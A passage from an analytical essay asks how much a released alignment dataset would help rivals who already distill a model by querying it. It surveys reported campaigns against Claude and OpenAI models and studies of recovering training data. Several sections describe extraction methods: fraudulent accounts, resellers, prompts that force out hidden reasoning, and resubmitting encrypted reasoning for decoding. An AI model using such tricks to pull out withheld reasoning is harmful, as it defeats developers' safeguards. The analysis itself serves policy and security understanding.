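The first stage also weakens one argument that a secret dataset is valuable. Rejected answers don't appear in a finished model's output, but Maiya and colleagues generated theirs with the student model itself. These may even be more useful than the original developer's, because they show the faults that training needs to remove from this particular student.

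Three models can agree with each other without matching a particular assistant. Claude's constitution is far longer than ten sentences and leaves much to judgment, so two developers could follow it faithfully and end up with different models. But the trait test needs only a model's answers, so a rival could run it on Claude through the API, compare the ranking with its own model's, and revise its description wherever the two differ.

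## What DeepSeek and others have taken by querying

Commercial rivals query American models on a far larger scale than any researcher has. They don't publish what they collect, so almost everything outsiders know about the practice comes from the American developers and the US government, both of which want to stop it. These accounts are one-sided and leave out most of the underlying records, but they are still the best evidence of what real rivals ask models for, and so of whether those rivals would want an alignment dataset.

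### The DeepSeek dispute

Bloomberg News reported in January 2025 that security researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had seen people extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API the previous autumn. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek. Microsoft alerted OpenAI but published no logs, so outsiders don't know what these people asked or what they did with the answers.

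DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and within days OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute, reports that OpenAI and Microsoft claimed R1 had learned partly from ChatGPT. That would help explain how DeepSeek built the model so cheaply. OpenAI offered no evidence that others could check.

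Training on ordinary ChatGPT answers was common practice, used for Vicuna and many other models. It would have been more serious for DeepSeek to train on the reasoning of OpenAI's o1, because OpenAI hid that reasoning and DeepSeek would have needed a trick to extract it. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, describes this trick as the substance of OpenAI's accusation.

DeepSeek has answered mainly in technical papers. In its December 2024 report on V3, the model from which it developed R1, it said an earlier DeepSeek model wrote V3's example answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek added that V3's base model had learned only from web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly, but it denied deliberately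 adding such text in the last phase of the base model's training. It also told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models.

These statements don't cover the few thousand worked examples that R1 trained on before its main reinforcement learning. The original R1 paper lists several ways DeepSeek tried to collect them, including prompting models for detailed answers, but it doesn't name the models. DeepSeek released R1's parameters but not its training data, so nobody outside the company can check where the examples came from. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood pointed out that DeepSeek's paper describes using external data to improve R1. But ordinary web text is also external data, so this is not an admission that DeepSeek queried OpenAI.

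In a February 12, 2026, memo to the House select committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade its defenses, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). The FDD brief adds that DeepSeek employees allegedly reached the models through third-party routers and unauthorized resellers. OpenAI also told the House that most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

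Some of these claims are better supported than others. DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data contained answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek's employees also queried its models through intermediaries, and it is in a good position to know because it can see its own traffic. But it can't see DeepSeek's training runs, so it is much less able to tell whether the answers went into R1. Nobody has shown publicly how much worse R1 would have been without them. According to Caixin, the American companies have preferred lobbying to lawsuits, so they have not used the courts to demand DeepSeek's training records.

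### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic has published much more than OpenAI. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it accused Alibaba in a letter to the Senate, and in September it published figures for five companies. The daily averages below are the totals divided by the number of days.

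| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | – |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | – |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | – |
| June | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May through July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
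| September | Moonshot | May through July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives the dates of the June accusation, and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, gives its total. The two figures for Alibaba cover periods that overlap by five weeks, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If both are complete, Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from June 6 to the end of July, more than three times its earlier rate. That is consistent with Anthropic's reported peak of nearly 3 million a day. DeepSeek's increase was larger, with about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of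 July as Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and reports from other firms that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic hasn't released the data behind these findings, so outsiders can judge whether the method is sensible but can't repeat the analysis. In the Senate, Toner carefully described the 16 million interactions as ones that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts".

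The companies share suppliers. Resellers of access to Claude mix many customers' requests together, and Anthropic found that some accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Assigning every exchange to the right company must be difficult, so the totals are probably less exact than they look.

An exchange also doesn't always produce a new training example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to some people using its models in coding tools. Both companies saved exchanges for training, but Anthropic says only that Moonshot kept "at least a portion" of them. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had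 already collected. Alibaba used Claude partly for engineering help in building its training systems.

These forwarded requests may be better material for copying a model than prompts a company writes itself, because they show what real users ask. The shared conversations that Vicuna's makers collected had the same advantage. A company can also get such material without querying Claude at all. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, to collect customers' requests and the models' replies.

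### The US government's case and China's reply

In a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency alleged that six companies had been taking data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, amounting to billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (known in China as Zhipu). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' conclusion that such campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

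The agencies also wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that this wording is cautious, since a government can be aware of something without directing it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state coordination.

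The advisory names the models each company queried, but the details don't fully support its claims about R1. By SecureWorld's account, the agencies say that DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of R1 and V3, and they list its targets as Claude 3.7, three later Claude models, Gemini 2.5, several versions of GPT-4, GPT-5 and Grok 4. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, and Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out later that year. Of the models listed, only the GPT-4 versions could have helped train the original R1. The others could have contributed to updates that DeepSeek released under the same names, but not to the models that started the dispute.

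The agencies called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 "misleading" because it leaves out the cost of data acquired by distillation. The figure does leave out a lot, but DeepSeek explained in its V3 report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. It was misleading mainly when other people cited it as the full cost of building the model.

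In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. The September advisory repeated the charge and said Moonshot had used Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report doesn't clearly back this up. It says Moonshot mostly queried Opus, an older line of Claude models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. The government may have evidence that Anthropic left out, but there is less public support for the charge that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable data than for the charge that it distilled Claude at all.

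On September 30 OpenAI made its own accusation, which Johnson (2026) covered in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Starting on July 1, OpenAI had noticed attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decode it and write it out. On July 24 and 25 OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fit this pattern, and by July 28 there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding more "for security reasons". Anthropic had described a similar trick in its September report and attributed it to Moonshot and DeepSeek. This makes OpenAI's claim more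 plausible, though several groups could have discovered the same trick.

The 16,000 prompts could have produced enough reasoning traces to improve a model, though they are far fewer than the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot. Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 model improved greatly at mathematics after training on 1,000 reasoning traces. The prompts would have produced more traces than that if a tenth of them had worked.

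China rejects the allegations. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on July 27 in response to the White House, China's Ministry of Commerce said the US claims "lack any actual evidence" and amount to a double standard, because many American companies have themselves distilled Chinese models. The ministry gave no evidence for its own claim about American companies. After the September advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

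The ministry's most substantive argument is that Chinese models sometimes appear too soon after the American ones to have been copied from them. That timing is some evidence against claims that a company copied an entire model, but weaker evidence against the claim that it added some of a new model's answers late in post-training. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, and supervised fine-tuning on a modest dataset takes hours or days.

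### What the companies wanted

Anthropic and the agencies both describe what each company was looking for, and the lists are mostly about skill.

| Company | Targets, according to Anthropic | Added by the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning, grading answers against rubrics, rewording politically sensitive answers | Legal work, use of software functions, creative and occupational writing |
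| Moonshot | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Mathematics |
| MiniMax | Coding by agents, tool use | Data for reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | Software engineering, low-level code for AI chips, long tasks by agents | Customer service |
| Zhipu | Reasoning traces, grading answers, cybersecurity | – |
| Xiaomi | Rebuilt coding sessions, grading answers | – |

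Neither Anthropic nor the agencies report a company querying Claude in bulk to collect its refusals, its handling of ethical dilemmas or its honesty under pressure. Of the uses they do report, creative writing and customer service come closest, since both depend heavily on manner. But even in those cases, a company may have wanted a competent product more than one that acts like Claude.

DeepSeek's two unusual requests in February are more informative. In the first, it gave Claude answers to grade against rubrics, so that the grades could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic didn't say what the rubrics covered, and they may have had nothing to do with conduct. Either way, DeepSeek seems to have had criteria already, or an easy way to write them, but no good judge. Zhipu and Xiaomi later used Claude as a judge too.

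A published alignment dataset would only partly meet this need. Its rubrics would give a rival criteria but no grader to apply them. Its preference pairs would contain judgments, but only of the original developer's answers, whereas a company doing reinforcement learning needs judgments of the answers its own model has just written. The company could train a scoring model on the pairs to supply these. That would be cheaper than paying for Claude to grade millions of answers, but the scoring model would probably be a worse judge, especially on subjects the pairs didn't cover.

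The second kind of request, for "censorship-safe" answers to political questions, produced the only data about conduct that Anthropic identified in the February campaigns. DeepSeek was using Claude as a skilled writer to produce examples of DeepSeek's own policy, rather than copying Claude's conduct. Anthropic's own examples on the same subjects would have been counterproductive, since DeepSeek wanted to train its model to stop giving answers like those.

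The public record suggests that there is little demand for another company's alignment data. A rival that writes its own rules mainly needs a capable model to write and grade examples that follow those rules, and it can pay for access to one.

That conclusion is somewhat uncertain, because Anthropic could easily miss a small campaign to copy conduct. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were the smallest total in February, and Lambert thought they would make a "negligible" difference to its next model. But if each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 150 million, fifty times as many as in the ethical-advice conversations that Anthropic used on Claude. A company could collect a lot of conduct data during a campaign aimed at coding without anyone noticing that part of it.

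Companies may also copy some of Claude's conduct without trying, since training on a broad mix of ordinary conversations can pass on some of the teacher model's habits and restraint. The requests that Moonshot allegedly forwarded from its customers were probably varied enough for that. A company that has been saving such conversations has less reason to query Claude specifically for its conduct, and less to gain from an alignment dataset that teaches it.

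In 2026, the companies tried hardest to extract hidden reasoning. Alibaba added a fixed prompt to its requests that made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek took Claude's coded references to its reasoning and sent them back to it in new sessions. Another company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed their systems to block some of these methods.

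This effort shows that rivals would value reasoning traces most in a released dataset. Traces of a model weighing a hard ethical case would interest companies that want good reasoning in general, whatever they think of Claude's ethics. A developer could probably publish plain answers to the same prompts without giving rivals much of what they had tried hard to get.

### How much the answers helped

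The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy. But Lambert, responding in February to Anthropic's first disclosure, wrote that he wouldn't call it "a crucial factor" in the Chinese laboratories' post-training.

Lambert still took the disclosure seriously and estimated how much text it represented. Moonshot and MiniMax together accounted for about 16.4 million exchanges. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, the total was roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens by his estimate. He compared this with the 20 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning data used for Olmo 3 and thought that increasing such a dataset tenfold would be quite reasonable. By that standard, the two companies had collected enough to improve their models' post-training meaningfully.

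The estimate depends almost entirely on the length of an exchange, which Anthropic didn't disclose. Ten thousand tokens, or about 7,500 words, is very long for a reply but more normal for a full exchange between a coding agent and a model, because the agent usually resends the whole conversation at every step. In that case, most of the text is repeated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 500 tokens to the conversation. The average exchange contains 12,750 tokens, well within Lambert's range, but only 500 of them are new. At 500 new tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected about 8 billion tokens of distinct text, which is less than half the size of Olmo 3's dataset instead of ten or twenty times its size.

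The agencies' figure doesn't help us choose between these estimates. Taken literally, billions of tokens over millions of exchanges is around a thousand tokens each, but the phrase is probably too loose to support that calculation. The totals for the later campaigns are higher but still uncertain. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens at Lambert's lengths and about 75 billion at 500 tokens each.

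Lambert also warned that the quantity of answers is a crude measure of their value. Adding a teacher model's answers to a student's training has often made the student worse, for reasons researchers couldn't predict. Using the answers well is a research problem, and he expects Chinese laboratories have become good at it. They have a strong reason to, because US export controls limit the chips they can buy.

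A laboratory with plenty of chips can run models on them to write and clean training data. Ai2 didn't own enough chips to do this for Olmo 3, so it used millions of hours of chip time on the Frontier supercomputer, along with cloud-computing credits for researchers. A laboratory short of chips can also pay for access to someone else's model, which Lambert calls a shortcut to more computing power. On this view, much of what Moonshot or Alibaba obtained from Claude was work rather than secrets. They needed a great deal of text written, checked and graded, and Claude was the best model available for the job. An alignment dataset would save a rival some of that work, but only on the narrow range of subjects it covered, while the model behind the API can do new work on any subject.

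Lambert's judgment is now somewhat out of date. He was writing about 16 million exchanges, and he dismissed DeepSeek's share because of a total that DeepSeek later exceeded many times over. He also acknowledged that the companies might have used Claude and other American models in undetected ways. The agencies had more campaigns to consider, and perhaps secret evidence. But a count of exchanges isn't enough to support their conclusion that distillation is the core of a company's strategy. That would require knowing how much the company spent on everything else, including its own reinforcement learning, data and research.

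The two views also differ partly because the agencies are describing what the companies intended, while Lambert is mostly describing what distillation did for their models. Distillation can improve a company's models a little or a lot, whether it is central to the company's plans or a side project.

No public source isolates the effect of training on Claude's answers in a finished model. Kimi K3's high scores don't isolate it either, because the model also benefited from Moonshot's own engineering. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba could each measure the effect by training a model with and without Claude's answers, but they have strong reasons not to publish the result. Outsiders can't run that test because they lack the companies' unfinished models and the answers the companies collected.

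Anthropic came closest in its September report, where it wrote that its own distillation research had produced "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the companies had taken. It gave no scores and didn't name the student models, so readers can't tell whether the improvement amounted to a few points or most of the gap with Claude. It also reported no experiment on how much of Claude's honesty, tone or judgment the students picked up.

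## What a dataset contains that a model's answers do not

A rival with millions of a model's answers still lacks the developer's training data. How much releasing that data would help the rival depends on which parts it can rebuild by querying the model.

| Part of the dataset | Can querying recover it? | What a rival can do without the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Largely | Send a prompt and keep the answer |
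| Prompts | No, the rival has to bring its own | Write them, have a model write them, or collect them from users |
| Rejected answers | Only approximately | Use answers from a weaker model, or from its own |
| Preference labels | Only approximately | Ask the model which of two answers is better |
| Rubrics | Only approximately | Write criteria from the developer's published rules |
| RL tasks | Partly | Have a model draft tasks, then build the tools and settings |
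| Synthetic documents | In substance | Have any good model write stories and articles from the published rules |
| Reasoning traces | Seldom in full | Work from summaries, or have the model explain an answer afterward |
| What the developer kept, and in what proportion | No | Train on many mixtures and compare the results |

A rival may not need the parts of a dataset that it can't recover by querying the model. A dataset affects behavior only by changing the model's parameters, and anyone with an account can observe the resulting behavior. If two developers used different rubrics but their models answered every prompt identically, a rival copying either model wouldn't need the rubric.

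The parts of a dataset that a model's answers don't reveal help a copier in narrower ways. With them, a rival may need fewer examples to train the same behavior, and may get examples of situations it would not have thought to ask the model about. They would also show how the developer works, which could help a rival build a better model of its own. That would be a commercial loss for the developer, but it is a separate problem from a rival cheaply copying the model's behavior.

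### Answers and prompts

Example answers are the easiest part of a dataset for a rival to replace by querying the model. The queried answers can also reflect the finished model better than the originals, because developers use example answers early in post-training and later stages change how the model responds. If a developer's file held a gentle answer to the warfarin question and reinforcement learning later made the model blunter, the API would return the blunt version. A rival that trained only on the file would copy the model's earlier behavior.

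Answers can even pass on traits that the rival doesn't want, such as the name of the model that wrote them. Some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, attributes this to supervised fine-tuning on Claude's text, which teaches a student model the clusters of words that often appear in it. Claude conversations posted on the web could have had the same effect.

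Prompts are harder to replace, because a rival learns only how the model answers the rival's own questions. Lambert writes that getting prompts is now "often the hardest part" of building a dataset for supervised fine-tuning. He especially means prompts that come with a carefully designed environment, such as a simulated workplace with tools, which the developer can reuse for reinforcement learning.

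A small calculation shows why more answers can't make up for missing prompts. Let $c$ be the share of relevant situations that the rival's prompts cover. Let $a$ be how often the student acts like the original in those situations, and $b$ how often it does so in the rest. Overall agreement is

$$A = c\,a + (1-c)\,b$$

With invented values of $c=0.6$, $a=0.95$ and $b=0.70$, agreement is 85 percent. Buying more answers to the same prompts might raise $a$ to 0.97, but agreement would rise to only 86.2 percent. Prompts that covered every situation would raise it to 95 percent. Hasan's experiment is consistent with this, since eight times as many answers hardly changed how often the student's refusals matched the teacher's, although a very small student could also explain that result.

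For a real rival, $c$ depends on the behavior. Ordinary user requests will cover tone and layout almost completely but rare situations badly. If one conversation in 5,000 contained a serious ethical dilemma, a rival would need five million conversations to find 1,000 of them. It could instead have a model write the dilemmas, and Anthropic has published the rules to write them from and an outline of its procedure. A rival following that procedure would quickly get plausible prompts, but it wouldn't know which of them had changed Claude's behavior in testing.

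The public reasoning dataset OpenThoughts 3 was developed through more than 1,000 experiments, which tested its ingredients separately. Taking questions from the one or two best sources produced better student models than mixing many sources, and choosing harder questions also helped. Collecting up to 16 answers to each question was an effective way to enlarge the dataset. Checking the answers and discarding suspect ones brought no significant improvement.

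In OpenThoughts 3, the choice of questions mattered a good deal, while the answers needed less care than one might expect. If alignment data works the same way, a rival could keep a released dataset's prompts and collect new answers from whichever model it preferred, so a developer who published only the prompts would still give away much of the value. However, OpenThoughts 3 covers mathematics, code and science, where a wrong answer can still show a useful way of working, whereas a bad answer to an ethical question may only teach bad conduct. The closest evidence about conduct, from Kutasov and colleagues' small set of ethical-advice conversations, also suggests that the choice of prompts matters.

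The OpenThoughts team's results also support Lambert's point that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Student models learned more from QwQ-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, than from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on some of the reasoning tests the students were being trained for. Lambert reports that Ai2 had similar trouble when it tried stronger teachers for its Olmo models.

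A rival trying to copy the behavior of a particular company's model can't switch teacher models so freely. It could have another model follow Claude's constitution, as Maiya and colleagues did with their own short constitutions, but the result would reflect that other model's interpretation of the constitution.

### Rejected answers, labels and rubrics

Ai2's work on Olmo 3 shows that bad answers can be useful for training. For one set of preference pairs, Ai2 took the better answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the worse ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Ai2's own model got worse when trained further on the better answers alone, and improved when trained on the pairs. It had apparently learned all it could from copying answers of that quality, but it could still learn from the difference between a good answer and a poor one.

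A rival who collects only good answers would miss that improvement. But Ai2's rejected answers came from a tiny model that anyone can download, so a rival could generate similar ones without a secret dataset. The original developer's rejected answers are more valuable when they show a fault that a weak model wouldn't have, such as the polite refusal in the warfarin pair. A weak model would more likely give dangerous advice, and pairs built from its mistakes would teach the student to avoid danger but not needless refusals.

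The labels do leave a trace in the trained model, and the loss used in DPO shows where. Let $y^{+}$ be the preferred answer and $y^{-}$ the rejected one, and let $s_0$ be the model before this stage of training and $s$ the model during it. For each pair, DPO minimizes

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{s(y^{+}\mid x)}{s_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{s(y^{-}\mid x)}{s_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

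Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from where it started. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the earlier model. Someone who could compute both answers' probabilities under both models could often work out which answer the developer preferred.

A rival with an API account can't do this. The newest closed models don't return probabilities, and developers don't normally sell access to the half-trained model $s_0$. The rival can see that the finished model rarely refuses the warfarin question, but it can't tell whether the developer trained refusals away or the model never refused. This hardly matters for copying the finished model, but it matters more when the rival's own base model has the fault, because the rival would learn from the label that the fault needs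 correcting.

The practical substitute is to ask the finished model which of two answers is better. Suppose its choice matches the developer's label with probability $a$, and the mismatches are random. The useful signal in each label then shrinks by a factor of $2a-1$, and the number of pairs the rival needs grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(2a-1)^2}$$

At 85 percent agreement, the rival needs about twice as many pairs, which is a nuisance but not a major obstacle. Errors that all lean in the same direction are worse. If the model consistently rates longer answers higher, the student will learn to write longer answers, and a million more pairs will only reinforce that tendency.

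Rubrics are harder to infer from answers, because answers that satisfy every criterion don't reveal how the criteria are weighted. In the invented warfarin rubric, naming the bleeding risk earns five points and plain wording earns one. An answer that does both looks the same whichever criterion counts for more. A rival could learn the weights only from situations where two criteria conflict, and would have to know which conflicts to set up. The model usually can't recite the rubric either, because normally only the grader sees it during training.

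A rival can still write a rubric from published rules and use the model as the grader, as DeepSeek did with Claude. Its rubric would probably match the original on easy cases. A released rubric would help most on close cases, such as deciding how many points a useful but slightly risky answer should lose. Those decisions account for much of the difference between one careful model and another, so I expect rubrics to be among the more valuable parts of a release for values and refusals.

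A rival can use the model itself to help create reinforcement learning tasks. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the companies querying Claude wanted either good answers to train on or "tens of thousands of unique tasks" for reinforcement learning. A single reply can contain a description of a pharmacy's app, an invented customer and the customer's question. But the rival still has to build the app, or a convincing imitation of it, and check that the grader rewards the right thing.

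Released tasks might also be a poor fit for the rival's model. A model learns most from tasks it sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and a developer will have chosen tasks that were this difficult for its own model. A weaker model may fail nearly all of them, and a model with different faults may pass the ones meant to correct Claude's. The rival would have to re-sort the tasks by testing them on its own model, though this would still be much cheaper than building them.

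### Reasoning traces

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) counts the extraction of reasoning among the most urgent kinds of unauthorized distillation. OpenAI's September 2026 post, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, gives one reason, which is that hidden reasoning can reveal "information withheld from the final answer". This applies to a model's conduct as well as its skills. When a model gives a short refusal, its reasoning trace may also show which rule it applied, what it inferred about the user and what would have changed its answer.

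The closest thing to a measurement of how much hiding the traces reduces what student models learn reportedly comes from Anthropic's October 2026 post on its defenses. Students trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 reportedly solved 80.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, compared with 71.8 percent for students trained on summarized reasoning. These figures are second-hand and therefore provisional. If they are right, students trained on the full traces solved 43 more of the 500 problems.

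How much the summaries helped depends on the student's score before training. If it began at 70 percent, the summaries barely improved its score, and nearly all the improvement came from the full traces. If it began at 40 percent, the summaries produced 79 percent as much improvement as the full traces. A rival would badly want the traces in the first case but could do fairly well without them in the second. The amount of data also matters, because more summaries might make up for their missing detail.

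OpenAI has reported a similar result. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) argues for protecting exact traces on cybersecurity grounds. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarizes the test behind this without giving scores. Student models trained on exact traces beat those trained on high-level summaries at coding and defensive security, even after light reinforcement learning. Both companies have a commercial reason to emphasize the value of what they hide, though that doesn't make their results wrong.

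The advantage of full traces may shrink if the rival trains its model further. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that, after reinforcement learning, small students did about as well whether they had first learned from approximate reasoning or from full traces. They argue that the borrowed reasoning only has to get the student solving some harder problems, and reinforcement learning then makes it reliable. They tested only mathematics, on students of at most 3 billion parameters. OpenAI's students apparently kept their advantage through a lighter round of training. The two results may differ because of the amount of reinforcement learning, the tasks or the model size.

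Lambert puts more weight on the traces. He thinks data without the reasoning taken directly from the model would be "very hard to train on". Companies have tried to get around this. Anthropic's February report describes DeepSeek asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Reasoning produced this way gives a plausible route to the answer, but it may leave out the false starts and corrections that Li and colleagues found useful to student models.

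All of these tests measure skill, mostly in coding and mathematics. None measures whether a student acts more like Claude, or refuses the same requests, after reading Claude's full reasoning. The effect could be larger for conduct, because a trace explains a judgment that the answer only shows. It could also be smaller, because a hard coding problem may take thousands of words of working, while a model can decide to warn someone about ibuprofen in a few sentences and put most of its reasons in the answer.

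A released alignment dataset might not contain any traces, as is the case with Anthropic's ethical-advice records. A developer whose records do include traces could remove them before publication, though this would leave researchers with less information for studying how the training works.

### Training on recovered data

Barbero and colleagues came close to comparing a released dataset with what a rival could get from the model. They recovered data from OLMo 2 and trained a new model on it. They could compare this model with one trained on the original data because Ai2 had published that data.

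The paper doesn't give a single figure for the share of the original dataset recovered. For each original record, the researchers searched a million texts generated by the model for the closest match in meaning, and scored the match on a scale where 1 means the same. They treated scores above 0.95 as clear cases of memorization, but any overall percentage would depend heavily on the cutoff chosen. Some records had very close matches and others didn't. The model was more likely to reproduce a record if similar material had appeared earlier in its training, or if the dataset contained several versions of the same problem.

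The training test used two copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. One learned from Ai2's original supervised fine-tuning examples and the other from about 930,000 recovered ones, which another model, Gemini 2.5, had helped to filter and process. The recovered set had nearly as many examples as the original but about a third less text, roughly 850 million tokens compared with 1.3 billion.

| Test | Original data | Recovered data |
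|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| Factual questions (PopQA) | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 59.5 | 59.2 |

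The model trained on recovered data averaged 49.7, against 50.9 for the original. Excluding the instruction-following test, it was slightly ahead, at 49.6 against 48.7. This seems to strongly support the view that a dataset adds little to what one can get from the model.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't include the base model before any fine-tuning. Scores on exam questions and factual recall come largely from a model's original training, as the Berkeley imitation study found, so two students with the same base model might score alike on them whatever data they received. Instruction following depends much more on post-training, and the student trained on the recovered data did far worse on that test, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit or a required format. This is closer to conduct than what most of the other tests measure,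 so the largest gap appeared in one of the areas that matter most for alignment data.

Barbero and colleagues suspect that their recovered set had too few examples of this kind. If so, the students differed because of the proportions of the data, which querying can't reveal. Once a test exposed the problem, a rival could fix it by adding more such examples, and the researchers suggest mixing recovered data with curated data for this reason. But the rival needs to know what to test for. Weak instruction following shows up on a standard benchmark, while a lack of examples about, say, users who hint at self-harm might go unnoticed for months.

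Finding good proportions by trial is expensive too. With eight kinds of data and three possible amounts of each, there are $3^8$, or 6,561, mixtures, though an experienced developer can rule out most of them by judgment and small tests. A released dataset would give the rival one mixture that had already worked, at least on the original developer's base model.

In a second test, Barbero and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 57,000 public mathematics problems. They then recovered problems from the trained model and used 57,000 of them to train a fresh copy of the base model the same way. The second model did about as well as the first on four mathematics tests, which surprised the researchers because the first model was small and had been trained on a relatively small dataset.

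Mathematics is a favorable case, however, because a program can do the grading, so training requires only problems and their correct answers. A rival that recovered a prompt for a conduct task would not have the rubric and would have to decide for itself what a good answer was.

The researchers conclude that distillation amounts to "indirectly training on the model's original dataset". In a loose sense this must be true, because the dataset shaped every answer the model gives. If it were also true in a strong sense, releasing the dataset would add little for anyone who had already distilled the model. The experiments don't establish the strong sense. The researchers deliberately elicited text resembling the training records, whereas an ordinary distiller collects answers to its own prompts. They also tested only open models, and each student had the same base model as its teacher or a closely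 related one. None of these conditions would hold for a company training its own base model on Claude's answers to coding questions.

### The experiment nobody seems to have published

A direct test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one on a developer's alignment data and the other on answers obtained by querying the developer's model at equal cost, and then measure which copy behaves more like the developer's model. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a model's conduct.

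Measuring the added value of release would require two more students. The first would get only some general training in following instructions, with neither the dataset nor the queried answers, to show how much the other students had learned. The second would get both the dataset and queried answers, for the same total spending as the student trained on queries alone. Comparing the second student with the queries-only student matters more than comparing the dataset with the queries, because a real rival could download the dataset and keep querying.

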